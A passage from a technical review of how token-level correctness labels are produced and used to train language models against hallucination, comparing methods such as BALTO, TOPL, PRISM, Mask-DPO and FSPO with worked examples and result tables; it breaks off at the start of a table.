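One feature measures how coherently a token changes when the references are present, because supported tokens are expected to change more coherently than invented ones. A second feature subtracts the influence that reached the token through earlier parts of the answer, because a correct conclusion may rest on facts the answer has already stated. A small classifier, trained on labelled answers, turns both features into a score. A final smoothing step favours runs of identical labels, since human annotators mark spans.

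The best version has an average precision of 0.59 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.46 for the best earlier method. Averaged over all levels of recall, the annotators did not mark about four in ten of the tokens it flags. That may be acceptable for highlighting suspicious passages to a reader, but it is a lot of noise for a training signal. Furumai and colleagues suggest using such signals to train generators but have not done so.

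### Labels for whole outputs

Chen and colleagues reward an output only if it contains no detected error, and they get this label from one verifier call. For each response, they retrieve eight passages from web pages saved in advance for the prompt. Qwen3-32B then reads the passages and the complete response and looks for contradictions.

This label is more lenient than Li and colleagues' verdict on invented details that no retrieved passage mentions. Such details pass because they don't contradict anything, whereas Li and colleagues' verifier would reject them as fabrications. Li and colleagues also obtain their strict sequence label differently, by deriving it from the claim-by-claim check. They use the same check to calculate the share of correct claims, which they use as a graded reward.

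Chen and colleagues compute the claim-based reward among their baselines with VeriScore, which retrieves four passages for each claim and checks the claims one at a time. They also use the percentage of correct claims in each response to build preference pairs. From eight responses to a prompt, they choose the pair with the largest gap in this percentage, considering only pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. Without this restriction, the model could learn to prefer a certain length instead of accuracy.

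Li and colleagues pair each original response with a corrected version. If the verifier finds a hallucination, the same model rechecks the finding and then makes the smallest repair it can. It replaces a number if possible, otherwise a name, and deletes the whole sentence only as a last resort. As with the two bridge summaries, comparing the two versions partly shows where the error is.

When labels are built from checks on individual claims, the effect of the verifier's mistakes also depends on how those checks are used. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2.4% of true claims. A completely correct response with 20 claims would still score 97.6% on average if the score is the share of claims accepted, but a strict verdict, which fails a response if any claim is rejected, would fail it about 38% of the time. Token labels would penalise only the claims that the verifier misjudged. The 38% figure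 assumes that mistakes are independent and that the strict verdict is assembled from claim checks. A verifier that reads the whole output at once may make different mistakes.

### What labelling costs

| Source of labels | Work required | Repeated for new outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | One edited copy of each text | No |
| Human marking | A person compares each answer with its references | No, the labels cover only the marked answers |
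| Claims mapped to tokens | One verifier call and text matching | Yes |
| Trained detector | Several critics or human annotations to build it, then direct scoring | Only the scoring |
| One verdict on the whole output | One retrieval and one verifier call | Yes |
| VeriScore | Claim extraction, then retrieval and a check for every claim | Yes |

Chen and colleagues report that whole-output checking processes two to four times as many responses as VeriScore in the same time, depending on response length. It is faster because it doesn't process documents again for each claim. Token labels may not take two to four times as long as a single verdict, though, because Li and colleagues already have the reference document and check all the claims in one call.

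In their setup, localisation takes little extra time. Asking the verifier to quote the erroneous fragments as well as judge the claims added 3.0% to detection time, or 0.12 seconds per response, which they estimate lengthens a training step by about 1%. The measurement covers only 15 responses, but a small increase is plausible because the verifier has to identify the error to judge a claim anyway. Checking the claims takes most of the time, and a reward based on the share of correct claims also requires it.

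### How accurate are a verifier's labels?

Li and colleagues had human annotators check their verifier on 90 samples, 30 from each of three datasets:

| Stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims as hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong tokens | 94.6% | 89.8% |

The weakest figure is the precision of the judgments, since nearly one in five claims that the verifier called hallucinated was not. The localisation figures, 94.6% and 89.8%, are higher partly because they cover only claims that the verifier had correctly called hallucinated. If the stages build on one another and their errors are independent, multiplying the rates suggests that about 77% of the tokens with a negative label are really wrong, and that about 74% of the wrong tokens get a negative label. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they describe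 the finished labels better than the localisation figures do.

The verifier's precision would also fall as training reduces hallucinations. Suppose it has the precision and recall in the table when one claim in ten is hallucinated, which implies that it rejects about 2.4% of true claims. If training cuts hallucinations to one claim in a hundred and the verifier still rejects the same shares of true and hallucinated claims, only about 28% of the claims it rejects would be hallucinated, so most penalties late in training would fall on true claims.

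### What happens when labels are wrong?

Li and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the labels while training Qwen3-8B with BALTO on FinLLM-Eval. Their combined score multiplies the share of responses without hallucinations by the share that contain at least as many claims as the untrained model's response.

| Labels | Without hallucinations | Enough claims | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
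| Unchanged | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| 20% of faithful tokens labelled hallucinated | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that mislabelling faithful tokens is more damaging than missing hallucinations. This is true when the two error rates are equal, but equal rates produce very different numbers of mistakes. In a response with 3 wrong and 60 faithful tokens, missing 20% of the wrong ones removes less than one label on average. Mislabelling 20% of the faithful ones adds 12 false penalties, so 12 of the 15 penalised tokens are faithful. It is somewhat surprising that the model still improved with this much mislabelling. The share of responses without hallucinations rose from 34.6% before training to 76.5% after.

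The human check suggests that the verifier's own labels are much less noisy than this. But the added noise was random, so its effects partly cancel out over many responses, while a verifier's mistakes are usually systematic. If a verifier regularly rejects correctly rounded figures, for example, training will discourage rounding.

The experiment also doesn't show whether token-level training is more or less sensitive to noise than sequence-level training, because Li and colleagues didn't add matching noise to the sequence-level baselines, such as flipped verdicts on some whole responses. All the reinforcement-learning methods did use the same verifier, so they were all exposed to its ordinary mistakes in extracting and judging claims.

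Huang and colleagues changed the labels more drastically. Their method, TOPL, trains a model to classify tokens as good or bad, then uses the trained model to write summaries. The original training set has 2.91 million labelled tokens, 32.8% of them labelled bad. For Qwen3-8B, they compared three smaller sets of about 1.4 million tokens each, in which roughly a third, half or two thirds of the tokens were labelled bad. The proportion made little difference to factuality.

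Training on 1.95 million good tokens and no bad ones worked clearly worse than training on 1.82 million tokens split evenly between good and bad. This makes sense, since a model that sees only good tokens can classify all of them correctly by always answering "good", without looking at the document.

Training with random labels substantially reduced the performance of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, as expected if the labels carry useful information. Surprisingly, it made Qwen3-8B more factual than the untrained model. Huang and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that Qwen models can improve under meaningless training signals. An improvement over the untrained Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the labels. Better evidence is a gain over the same training with random labels, or a gain that also appears in other model families. Li and colleagues' noise test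 also used Qwen3-8B and tested noise only up to 20%, so it doesn't show how much of BALTO's improvement depends on correct labels.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

A model may learn the wrong thing even from perfectly placed labels if the errors are unrealistic. Planted errors make up 32.8% of tokens in the FAVA training set, while natural errors make up 2.77% of tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers on FinLLM-Eval. These figures come from different tasks, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the proportion of errors matters little for TOPL, so the kind of error is probably a bigger concern than the frequency.

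Unlike a model's own errors, a planted error may be a word the model would almost never generate, in which case training the model to avoid it changes little. Planted errors can also be easier to detect. If an editor changes "November" to "October" but leaves "five months before work starts in April", the summary contradicts itself, and a model can find the error without reading the source. When a model generates the wrong "October" itself, it may also generate a matching "six months", as in the earlier example, which makes the error harder to detect.

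*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* also argues that artificial errors cover a limited range of patterns and may not reflect how models behave. TokenHD, the paper's method, therefore uses errors from sampled solutions. But one model's errors do not always represent another's. The detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical solutions has an F1 of 65 on new solutions from that model and only 41 on solutions from Gemini-2.0-Flash, although it transfers well to Claude-3.5-Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Labeling a model's own current outputs avoids this mismatch but requires a verifier throughout training.

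## How can a model be trained on labelled tokens in fixed text?

Labelling a fixed set of texts once avoids having to run a verifier throughout training. SFT, the usual method for training on fixed text, doesn't use correctness labels, so the objective has to change. Researchers have tried leaving suspect text out of the loss, lowering the probability of wrong tokens, contrasting wrong passages with right ones, and training the model to recognise wrong tokens.

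In the bridge summary, the training text reads "The council approved the bridge in October. Work starts in spring", but the month in the article is November. Suppose that after "The council approved the bridge in", the model gives October a probability of 0.50, September 0.30, November 0.15 and all other tokens 0.05 together. SFT on this text would make October even more likely.

### Leaving suspect text out

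The simplest remedy is to give each token a weight $m_t$ in the SFT loss and set it to 0 where the text is suspect:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If only "October" has a weight of 0, the model still learns from the other twelve tokens, and its probabilities for the month stay roughly the same. So masking keeps the model from learning the error from this text, but it doesn't correct a model that already gives October the highest probability.

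Kang and Hashimoto introduced an early method of this kind, loss truncation, in 2020. It uses no correctness labels and drops whole examples, treating a high loss as a sign of bad data. As Flores and Cohan (2024) describe it in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, training keeps a running list of example losses and ignores any example whose loss is above a cutoff, such as the 80th percentile. The method relies on unsupported text having a higher loss than supported text.

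Whole-example loss can mislead even when the model gives the error a low probability. If the model gives "October" a probability of 1% and each of the other twelve tokens 80%, the summary has a loss of 7.3, of which 4.6 comes from "October". A correct summary with less predictable wording, at 50% for each of thirteen tokens, has a loss of 9.0. A cutoff between the two would discard the correct summary and keep the wrong one. If the model gives the error a higher probability than the correct word, the error adds less to the loss than the correct word would. With the earlier probabilities, "October" adds only 0.7, while "November" would add 1.9.

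Flores and Cohan found similar problems when they fine-tuned BART-Large-XSum, a summarisation model, on five summarisation and simplification datasets. They counted a reference text as non-factual if it contained a name, number or date that was missing from its source. Before fine-tuning, factual and non-factual texts had similar losses. After one pass through the data, the non-factual texts had higher average losses on all five datasets, but the smallest gap was between 0.049 and 0.043. The two distributions overlapped too much for a cutoff to separate them.

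The loss of a whole example hides the error because most of its tokens are not names, numbers or dates. When Flores and Cohan looked only at those entities, the difference in loss between supported and unsupported ones was much clearer on four of the five datasets. On Cochrane, a set of medical abstracts, unsupported entities had an average loss of 1.59 and supported ones 0.33. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-line summaries, unsupported entities had the lower average loss, at 0.95 compared with 1.35 for supported ones.

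A refinement of loss truncation calculates the cutoff score from entity tokens alone, but still keeps or drops the whole example. Compared with ordinary loss truncation, it reduced the share of outputs with an unsupported entity from 42.7% to 20.6% on Cochrane and from 14.2% to 6.9% on ASSET, a simplification dataset. On the other three datasets, the share rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. The Cochrane summaries' ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the references, also fell from 37.6 to 21.8, so the summaries may have lost useful content along with the errors.

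Another of their experiments compares two granularities more directly. They used the same entity check to remove either the offending sentences or the entire examples that contained them:

| Dataset | Hallucination rate, sentences dropped | Hallucination rate, examples dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 32.0% | 66.7% |
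| XSum | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Dropping sentences worked far better than dropping whole examples on CNN/DailyMail, where it kept 285,160 of 287,113 training examples instead of 187,465. On XSum the two methods remove almost the same data, because each summary is a single sentence. On Cochrane, dropping whole examples worked better, even though it left only 245 of 3,568 training examples. These comparisons are limited because the two methods leave different amounts of training data, each result comes from one run, and the same check cleaned the data and graded the outputs.

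### Softening risky spans

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, add a penalty on risky tokens to ordinary SFT. They divide each training response into minimal facts and give each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. A sentence also inherits the highest risk among the sentences it directly relies on. If "six months before work starts" depends on the October date, it is at least as risky as the sentence that gave the date. The objective is

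$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRISM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_{t}\alpha_t\big(-\log(1-p_t)\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the training token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ the number of tokens in factual spans and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the sentence's risk if the token lies in a factual span and passes two tests, and is 0 otherwise. First, the token must be the model's top choice. Second, it must remain the top choice after a hypothetical cut in which its probability shrinks by the risk score and the other tokens share the difference in proportion to their own probabilities. Xu and colleagues include the second test because they don't want the penalty to steer the model towards a continuation that the training text doesn't contain.

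At a risk of 0.2, the hypothetical cut would lower October's probability from 0.50 to 0.40 and raise September's to 0.36. October would still be more likely, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.3, October would fall to 0.35 and September would rise to 0.39, so the penalty does not apply. At a risk of 1, no token can pass this test. PRISM therefore penalises moderately doubtful tokens but not those in a sentence that is certainly unsupported, which seems like a flaw if the aim is to remove errors.

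The penalty is also weak compared with the SFT term. At a probability of 0.50, SFT raises October's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) with a strength of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a risk of 0.2, the penalty lowers it with a strength of 0.01, ignoring the different normalisation of the two terms. October still becomes more likely, and the penalty only keeps the model from becoming fully certain. The penalty would have more effect if the SFT loss skipped risky spans. The published equation includes them, although the ablation lists a mask that removes them as part of the full method.

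The ablation with Qwen3-4B gives little reason to prefer any variant. The average score on three factual benchmarks was 74.0 for SFT, 73.8 with masking alone, 74.3 with the penalty alone and 74.5 with both. Varying $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 gave scores between 73.7 and 74.5 with no clear trend, so a difference of half a point could easily be noise.

PRISM's gains over SFT were larger on Qwen3-8B (73.0 to 75.7) and Llama-3.1-8B (71.5 to 72.9). NOVA, which filters out whole examples that the model finds unfamiliar, reached 74.9 on Qwen3-8B but only 67.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. PRISM was more consistent, but the two methods select text by different criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity.

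### Making wrong tokens less likely

PRISM's penalty comes from unlikelihood training, an approach from 2019 that directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. For a wrong token $y$ with probability $p_y$, it minimises

$$\ell = -\log(1-p_y)$$

while correct tokens can keep the ordinary SFT loss. To see where the probability goes, let $z_k$ be the logit of token $k$. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, has the derivatives $\partial p_y/\partial z_y = p_y(1-p_y)$ and $\partial p_y/\partial z_k = -p_y p_k$ for every other token $k$. Multiplying both by $\partial \ell/\partial p_y = 1/(1-p_y)$ gives

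$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\,p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so October's logit falls and all the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The formula has no term that specifically raises November's logit. The table shows one step of size 1 on the logits for this method and for SFT on the corrected summary, with all other tokens treated as one.

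| Next token | Before | Unlikelihood on "October" | SFT on "November" |
|---|---|---|---|
| October (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| September (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| November (right) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Others | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Both updates reduce the probability of October by about the same amount, but unlikelihood moves roughly three quarters of the freed probability to September, which becomes the new top choice. If the model had ranked November second, the same update would have corrected the summary. Unlikelihood training is therefore most useful when the right answer is already the model's second choice. Real training changes weights that all tokens share, so the numbers would differ, but the objective still contains no information about the right month.

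This is a bigger problem with fixed text than with on-policy training. A model that generates its own training text would soon write "September", and the verifier would label that as wrong too. A fixed dataset contains only the errors that someone planted or collected, which may not include "September".

Unlikelihood training may also be unstable. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Negative Self-Distillation* that it makes losses and gradients explode on tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as punctuation. They study mathematical reasoning on the model's own outputs, not factuality, but the formula is the same. The loss does grow without limit as $p_y$ approaches 1, but their appendix shows that the gradient on the logit equals $p_y$, so it cannot exceed 1.

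The more serious problem is that unlikelihood penalizes a labelled token more strongly when the model gave it a higher probability, even if the token is harmless. Suppose the labels mark the span "in October", and the model gave "in" a probability of 0.95 and "October" a probability of 0.50. Unlikelihood then pushes down the harmless "in" with a strength of 0.95 and the wrong month with a strength of only 0.50. Labelling only the wrong token would avoid this, but annotators and detectors often mark whole spans.

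Pei and colleagues replace the loss with a bounded version, $1/(2-p_y)$, whose gradient on the logit is

$$\frac{p_y(1-p_y)}{(2-p_y)^2}$$

This reverses the order in the example, with a strength of about 0.04 for "in" and 0.11 for "October". But it would also correct an error only weakly when the model gives it a high probability. If the model gave "October" a probability of 0.95, the strength would be only 0.04. This seems like a poor choice for factual errors, since the high-probability ones most need correcting.

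Bounding the loss alone didn't make training stable either. Pei and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its original version. When they removed this penalty, training of Qwen3-4B with the bounded loss collapsed at around step 120. Their method chooses which tokens to penalise by comparing two prompts, so a method with correctness labels might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that training with a loss that mainly lowers probabilities requires some way to limit other changes to the model.

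### Contrasting right and wrong passages

Preference training provides a positive target as well as a negative one. Ordinary DPO rewards everything in the preferred output and penalises everything in the other, even when both mix right and wrong statements. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove the parts of the comparison that would teach the wrong lesson. They sample several responses from the model, have a separate annotator model label every sentence, and pair the response that has the highest share of correct sentences with the one that has the lowest. If $C^+$ is the set of correct sentences in the preferred response and $W^-$ the set of incorrect sentences in the other, the loss is

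$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{s\in C^+}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid\cdot)} - \beta\sum_{s\in W^-}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid\cdot)}\right)$$

where the dot stands for the prompt and all preceding sentences in the same response.

Suppose the preferred summary has the right month and start date but adds an invented cost, and the worse one is the October summary. DPO would reward the invented cost and penalise "Work starts in spring" in the October summary. Mask-DPO ignores both sentences, but it still penalises the whole sentence "The council approved the bridge in October", not just the month. If the preferred summary begins with the same six words, the penalty on them cancels. If it begins "Councillors backed the plan", nothing cancels, and Mask-DPO penalises the correct opening words along with "October".

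Gu and colleagues tested the mask on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same training method and the same annotator, ANAH-v2. Because ANAH-v2 labelled the training data and graded the results, they also used FactScore, a separate measure based on the share of correct facts. Both scores are percentages, and the test questions came from the same collection as the training data.

| Training | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
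|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 |
| Mask-DPO, pairs from another model | 59.4 | 21.3 |
| Mask-DPO, preferred responses written with a reference document | 39.4 | 16.2 |

This is good evidence that sentence labels add something to a response-level preference, because only the mask changes between the second and third rows. By either measure, though, DPO without the mask provides about two thirds of the total improvement. The mask doesn't seem to work by making responses less informative. FactScore counted 5.9 correct facts per response before training, 5.7 after DPO without the mask, and 5.9 after Mask-DPO.

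The source of the text mattered more than masking. Taking the pairs from InternLM2-7B reduced the ANAH-v2 score by 18 points, twice the size of the gain from masking. Showing the model a reference document only when it wrote the preferred responses made the trained model worse than the untrained one. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two prompts. The number of sentences also more than doubled, so the model may have learned to write in the detail that the document made possible, even when it didn't have the document. Off-policy preference training therefore works better here when the model itself writes the fixed text, under the same conditions in which it will later be used.

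Phrase-level training narrows the comparison further. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, work with models that describe images. They take correct descriptions and alter selected phrases to create hallucinated versions, for instance by changing a white shirt to a black dress. Their method, data-augmented phrase-level alignment (DPA), compares each correct phrase $c_i$ with its altered counterpart $h_i$:

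$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}$$

Here $P$ is the product of the probabilities of a phrase's tokens, given the text before it, and $N$ is the number of altered phrases.

For the bridge summary, the contrast uses only the probabilities of November (0.15) and October (0.50). The same logit step would raise November to 0.36 and lower October to 0.26. September would rise only from 0.30 to 0.33, because the loss doesn't act on its logit. Unlike unlikelihood training, the contrast trains the model towards the correct month, and it applies no loss to the rest of the summary. It needs a correct replacement for each wrong phrase, which is easy to get when someone created the error by editing correct text but much harder when the model made the error.

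DPA adds a second loss to keep the model close to a frozen copy of its original version. It compares the two at each token of a reference response $r$, and a constant sets its weight against $\mathcal{L}_a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_j\mid\cdot)\Big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_j\mid\cdot)-\log\pi_\theta(r_j\mid\cdot)\Big)$$

Sarkar and colleagues argue that sequence-level training reduces hallucination but weakens general ability, and their results partly support this. On CHAIR, which counts described objects that aren't in the image, DPA reduced the sentence-level rate of LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 50.0 to 41.4. HA-DPO, which trains on whole-response preferences, did better than the finer-grained DPA, reaching 38.2. On MME-Hall, a set of questions about objects in images, DPA raised the score from 648 to 665, while HA-DPO lowered it to 618. The two methods used different training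 data, so granularity may not explain the difference.

Despite its name, Token-Level DPO (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) doesn't use token-level correctness labels. It keeps DPO's single preference between two whole outputs and adds control over how far the model's predictions diverge from the reference model's at each token. For the two bridge summaries, it has no label marking the month as the error. Huang and colleagues include it among their token-level baselines, but its results show little about the value of token labels.

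### Learning to recognise wrong tokens

A model can also learn from labelled tokens without any direct change to their probabilities. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, train an image-description model to judge each token of a finished description. They remove the language-model head, the final layer that turns hidden states into word probabilities, and attach a small head that outputs the probability $q_k$ that token $k$ is correct. With a label $u_k$ of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the loss is

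$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\Big[u_k\log q_k+(1-u_k)\log(1-q_k)\Big]$$

which is binary cross-entropy averaged over the response.

They also trained a sequence-level version with the same data and settings, but computed the loss only at the last token of each response. The token-level version was slightly more accurate even at judging whole responses, at 83.1% against 81.1% with PaliGemma-3B and 88.2% against 86.7% with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

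Fu and colleagues then put the original language-model head back and used the altered model to generate text. The results were generally better when they weakened the LoRA update. PaliGemma's score on a counting test rose from 69.2 to 71.7 with the update at a quarter of its training strength, but fell to 12.5 at full strength. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's score rose from 55.0 to 67.5 at a quarter strength and to 61.7 at full strength. The share of hallucinated tokens in PaliGemma's image descriptions also fell from 4.4% to 0.2% at a quarter strength, but this share was measured with TLDR itself, so the model may only have learned to avoid what TLDR flags.

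Token-level off-policy labelling (TOPL), the method from Huang and colleagues, applies the same idea to text and stops before the last layers. On the October summary it works as follows:

1. The article and the summary pass through the first part of the network, which contains small trainable LoRA matrices. In Qwen3-8B these cover the first 30 of 36 layers.
2. The hidden state at each summary token passes through a normalisation step and then a binary head, which estimates the probability that the token is correct.
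3. The cross-entropy loss compares all thirteen estimates with the labels, which are 0 for "October" and 1 for the rest. Training adjusts the LoRA matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.
4. After training, the researchers discard the binary head and the added normalisation, and merge the LoRA update into the original weights. The remaining layers and the original language-model head then generate text as usual.

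If the model starts by giving every token a 90% chance of being correct, "October" accounts for nearly two thirds of the total loss, even though it is one token in thirteen. The other twelve labels don't require the model to favour the summary's wording, so it can classify "approved" as correct even if it would have written "backed". SFT would push it towards "approved". Huang and colleagues suggest that avoiding this pressure is one reason for TOPL's stronger results. These include a higher average score than their other methods on new summarisation datasets.

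The choice of layers also matters. Huang and colleagues applied LoRA to different layers and found that the middle layers produced the largest gains in factuality. Adding early layers helped further, but including the final layers brought little benefit or made results worse. They suspect that a classification objective cannot safely change the final layers because those layers are too closely tied to choosing words. This might also explain why TLDR's full-strength update broke PaliGemma, but the size of the update is another possible cause, since TLDR used a LoRA rank of 512 and TOPL a rank of 4.

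### Why would a classifier write more accurately?

The classification loss contains no term for the probability of generating a token. It therefore doesn't follow that the loss makes the model more likely to generate good tokens and less likely to generate bad ones, which is how Fu and colleagues explain the improvement. When the head classifies "October", it reads the hidden state at "October", which already includes that word. The model computes the probability of "October" one step earlier, from the state at "in". The loss can affect that probability only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share.

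Huang and colleagues propose a more specific explanation based on steering, a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states. The LoRA formula can be written as a sum of $r$ separate terms:

$$h' = Wh + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i\,(a_i^\top h)$$

where $a_i$ is a row of the matrix $A$ and $v_i$ a column of $B$. The number $a_i^\top h$ measures how strongly the hidden state matches a pattern, and the update adds the vector $v_i$ in proportion to that match. On their account, the rows of $A$ learn to detect signs that a token is factual or not, and the columns of $B$ push the state towards or away from factual text. The binary head needs both during training, and the push remains after the head is gone.

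One test of the detection half passes the hidden states of labelled tokens through $A$ and measures how well the result separates good tokens from bad ones. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. On Qwen3-8B, TOPL averaged 0.75, compared with 0.63 for both SFT and DPO, and 0.61 for a version of TOPL with one label per summary. This confirms that the update contains a detector, but TOPL trains the model to make this same separation. The test also uses tokens already in the text, whereas a detector that prevents errors has to respond before the model writes them.

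To check the steering half, they took the difference between the average representations of good and bad tokens, passed it through $B$, and added the result to the hidden states with a strength of $\lambda$:

$$\Delta h = \lambda(\mu_+-\mu_-)B$$

As $\lambda$ went from negative to positive, the factuality of TOPL's summaries rose and then fell, while that of the SFT model's summaries barely changed. Because this is an intervention and not just a correlation, it shows that the directions in $B$ can change how factual the output is.

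But the test doesn't show that TOPL works because of steering, or that steering depends on token labels. Steering also had a clear effect on DPO and on the version with one label per summary, though the effect on DPO was much smaller when it followed SFT. Huang and colleagues conclude that TOPL's distinctive part is its detector, which may apply the push more selectively. The steering test can't confirm that, because it adds a push they chose instead of one triggered by the detector. They also say they have not established that better separation in $A$ causes better results on new datasets.

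A simpler possibility is that training makes the model use the source more. To tell that "October" is wrong, the model has to look up the date in the article. Training may strengthen that lookup at every position, including at "in", just before the model chooses the month. The model would then write more accurately whether or not it has a separate detector for errors.

Scrambling $A$ while leaving $B$ intact would show whether the detector matters. Repeating the analysis on Qwen3-8B trained with random labels would also help, since those labels also made the model more factual.

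## Does token-level credit improve reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more factual when it assigns credit to parts of an output instead of giving the whole output one score. In the cleanest comparisons, the gain is about 2 to 4 percentage points. A poor rule for assigning credit can reduce factual accuracy by more than that.

An early proposal for language models, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), asked whether people could provide better rewards by marking the location and type of each error. It argued that one reward for a long text is a sparse signal, and that people struggle to compare two texts with different mixtures of faults. The newer methods below keep the local rewards but replace human annotators with an automatic verifier.

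### Where each algorithm puts the credit

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, introduced reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH). The model acts as its own verifier. It splits its response into sentences, extracts the claims from each one, and compares every claim with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It also rates the importance of each claim from 1 to 5. The truthfulness reward for a claim is

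$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(\text{verdict})\,|g(\text{importance})|$$

where $f$ is positive for a correct claim and negative for a false or unverifiable one, and $g$ turns the importance rating into a weight. The constant $\alpha$ balances this reward against a second one for informativeness. The second reward grows with the number and importance of the claims in a sentence, but more and more slowly. It discourages the model from avoiding penalties by refusing to answer or saying very little.

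RLFH puts the truthfulness reward on the last token of the claim, so in the bridge summary the penalty for the wrong month lands on "October". Other tokens can still share the blame, because RLFH trains with PPO, whose advantages take later rewards into account. If $V_t$ is the value model's prediction, just before token $t$, of all the reward still to come, the simplest form of the advantage is

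$$A_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Suppose a correct claim earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and the language model gets the month right half the time and the start of work right every time. Just before the month, the expected remaining reward is 0 for the month plus 1 for the start of work. "October" earns −1 and leaves an expected reward of 1, so its advantage is −1. The reward for "Spring" matches the value model's prediction, so its advantage is 0. In the earlier revenue example, the words "up from" would get a negative advantage because they make an invented figure more likely. RLFH can therefore penalise the earlier words that led to an error, provided the value model predicts well. BALTO cannot do this directly.

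Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, take a different approach with factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO). (They are a separate team from Li and colleagues, who developed BALTO.) A verifier compares each sentence of the model's reasoning with the evidence and gives it a verdict $v_j$ of 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the response is 1 or 0 for the final answer, plus the average of the sentence verdicts. GRPO turns that reward into an advantage $A_i$ for the whole response, and FSPO then flips its sign wherever the sentence verdict disagrees:

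$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} -A_i & \text{if } A_i v_j < 0\\ \phantom{-}A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So a contradicted sentence in an above-average response gets a penalty, and a supported sentence in a below-average response gets a reward. The size of the credit still depends on the rest of the group. With the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 from the earlier group of eight, a contradicted sentence gets −1.73 in the above-average response and −0.58 in a below-average one, so the penalty for the same error is about three times as large in the better response.

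Li and Ng argue that a supported or contradicted sentence always provides a gradient, even if the final answer is wrong. Their rule doesn't guarantee this, because an advantage of zero stays zero when its sign is flipped. FSPO therefore learns nothing from a group whose responses all have the same reward, although averaging sentence verdicts into the reward makes such ties less common.

BALTO removes the dependence on the group. Its advantages depend only on the labels within response $i$: −1 for a wrong token, $N_i^-/N_i^+$ for a faithful one and 0 for a neutral one, where $N_i^-$ and $N_i^+$ count the wrong and faithful tokens. If no faithful tokens exist, only the penalties remain. The objective is otherwise close to GRPO's:

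$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{BALTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\max(1,\,N_i^-+N_i^+)}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)A_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The two rules give very different total credit to the earlier 100-token response, which has 3 wrong, 60 faithful and 37 neutral tokens. BALTO's credits add up to zero. If FSPO used verdicts on claims and the response had an advantage of −0.58, the faithful tokens would get +34.6 in total, the wrong ones −1.7 and the neutral ones −21.4. The net credit would be about +11.5, even though the response was below average and contained an error. FSPO is therefore likely to encourage models to keep making claims, with some loss of accuracy.

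### Changing only where the reward goes

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of granularity. They collected the same kind of feedback on claims in each case but delivered it as one value for the whole response, at the end of each sentence, or at the end of each claim. They trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which often require several facts, and tested on other HotpotQA questions, SQuADv2 questions, and requests for biographies. The scores are FactScore percentages.

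| Model | Reward given for | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biography | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
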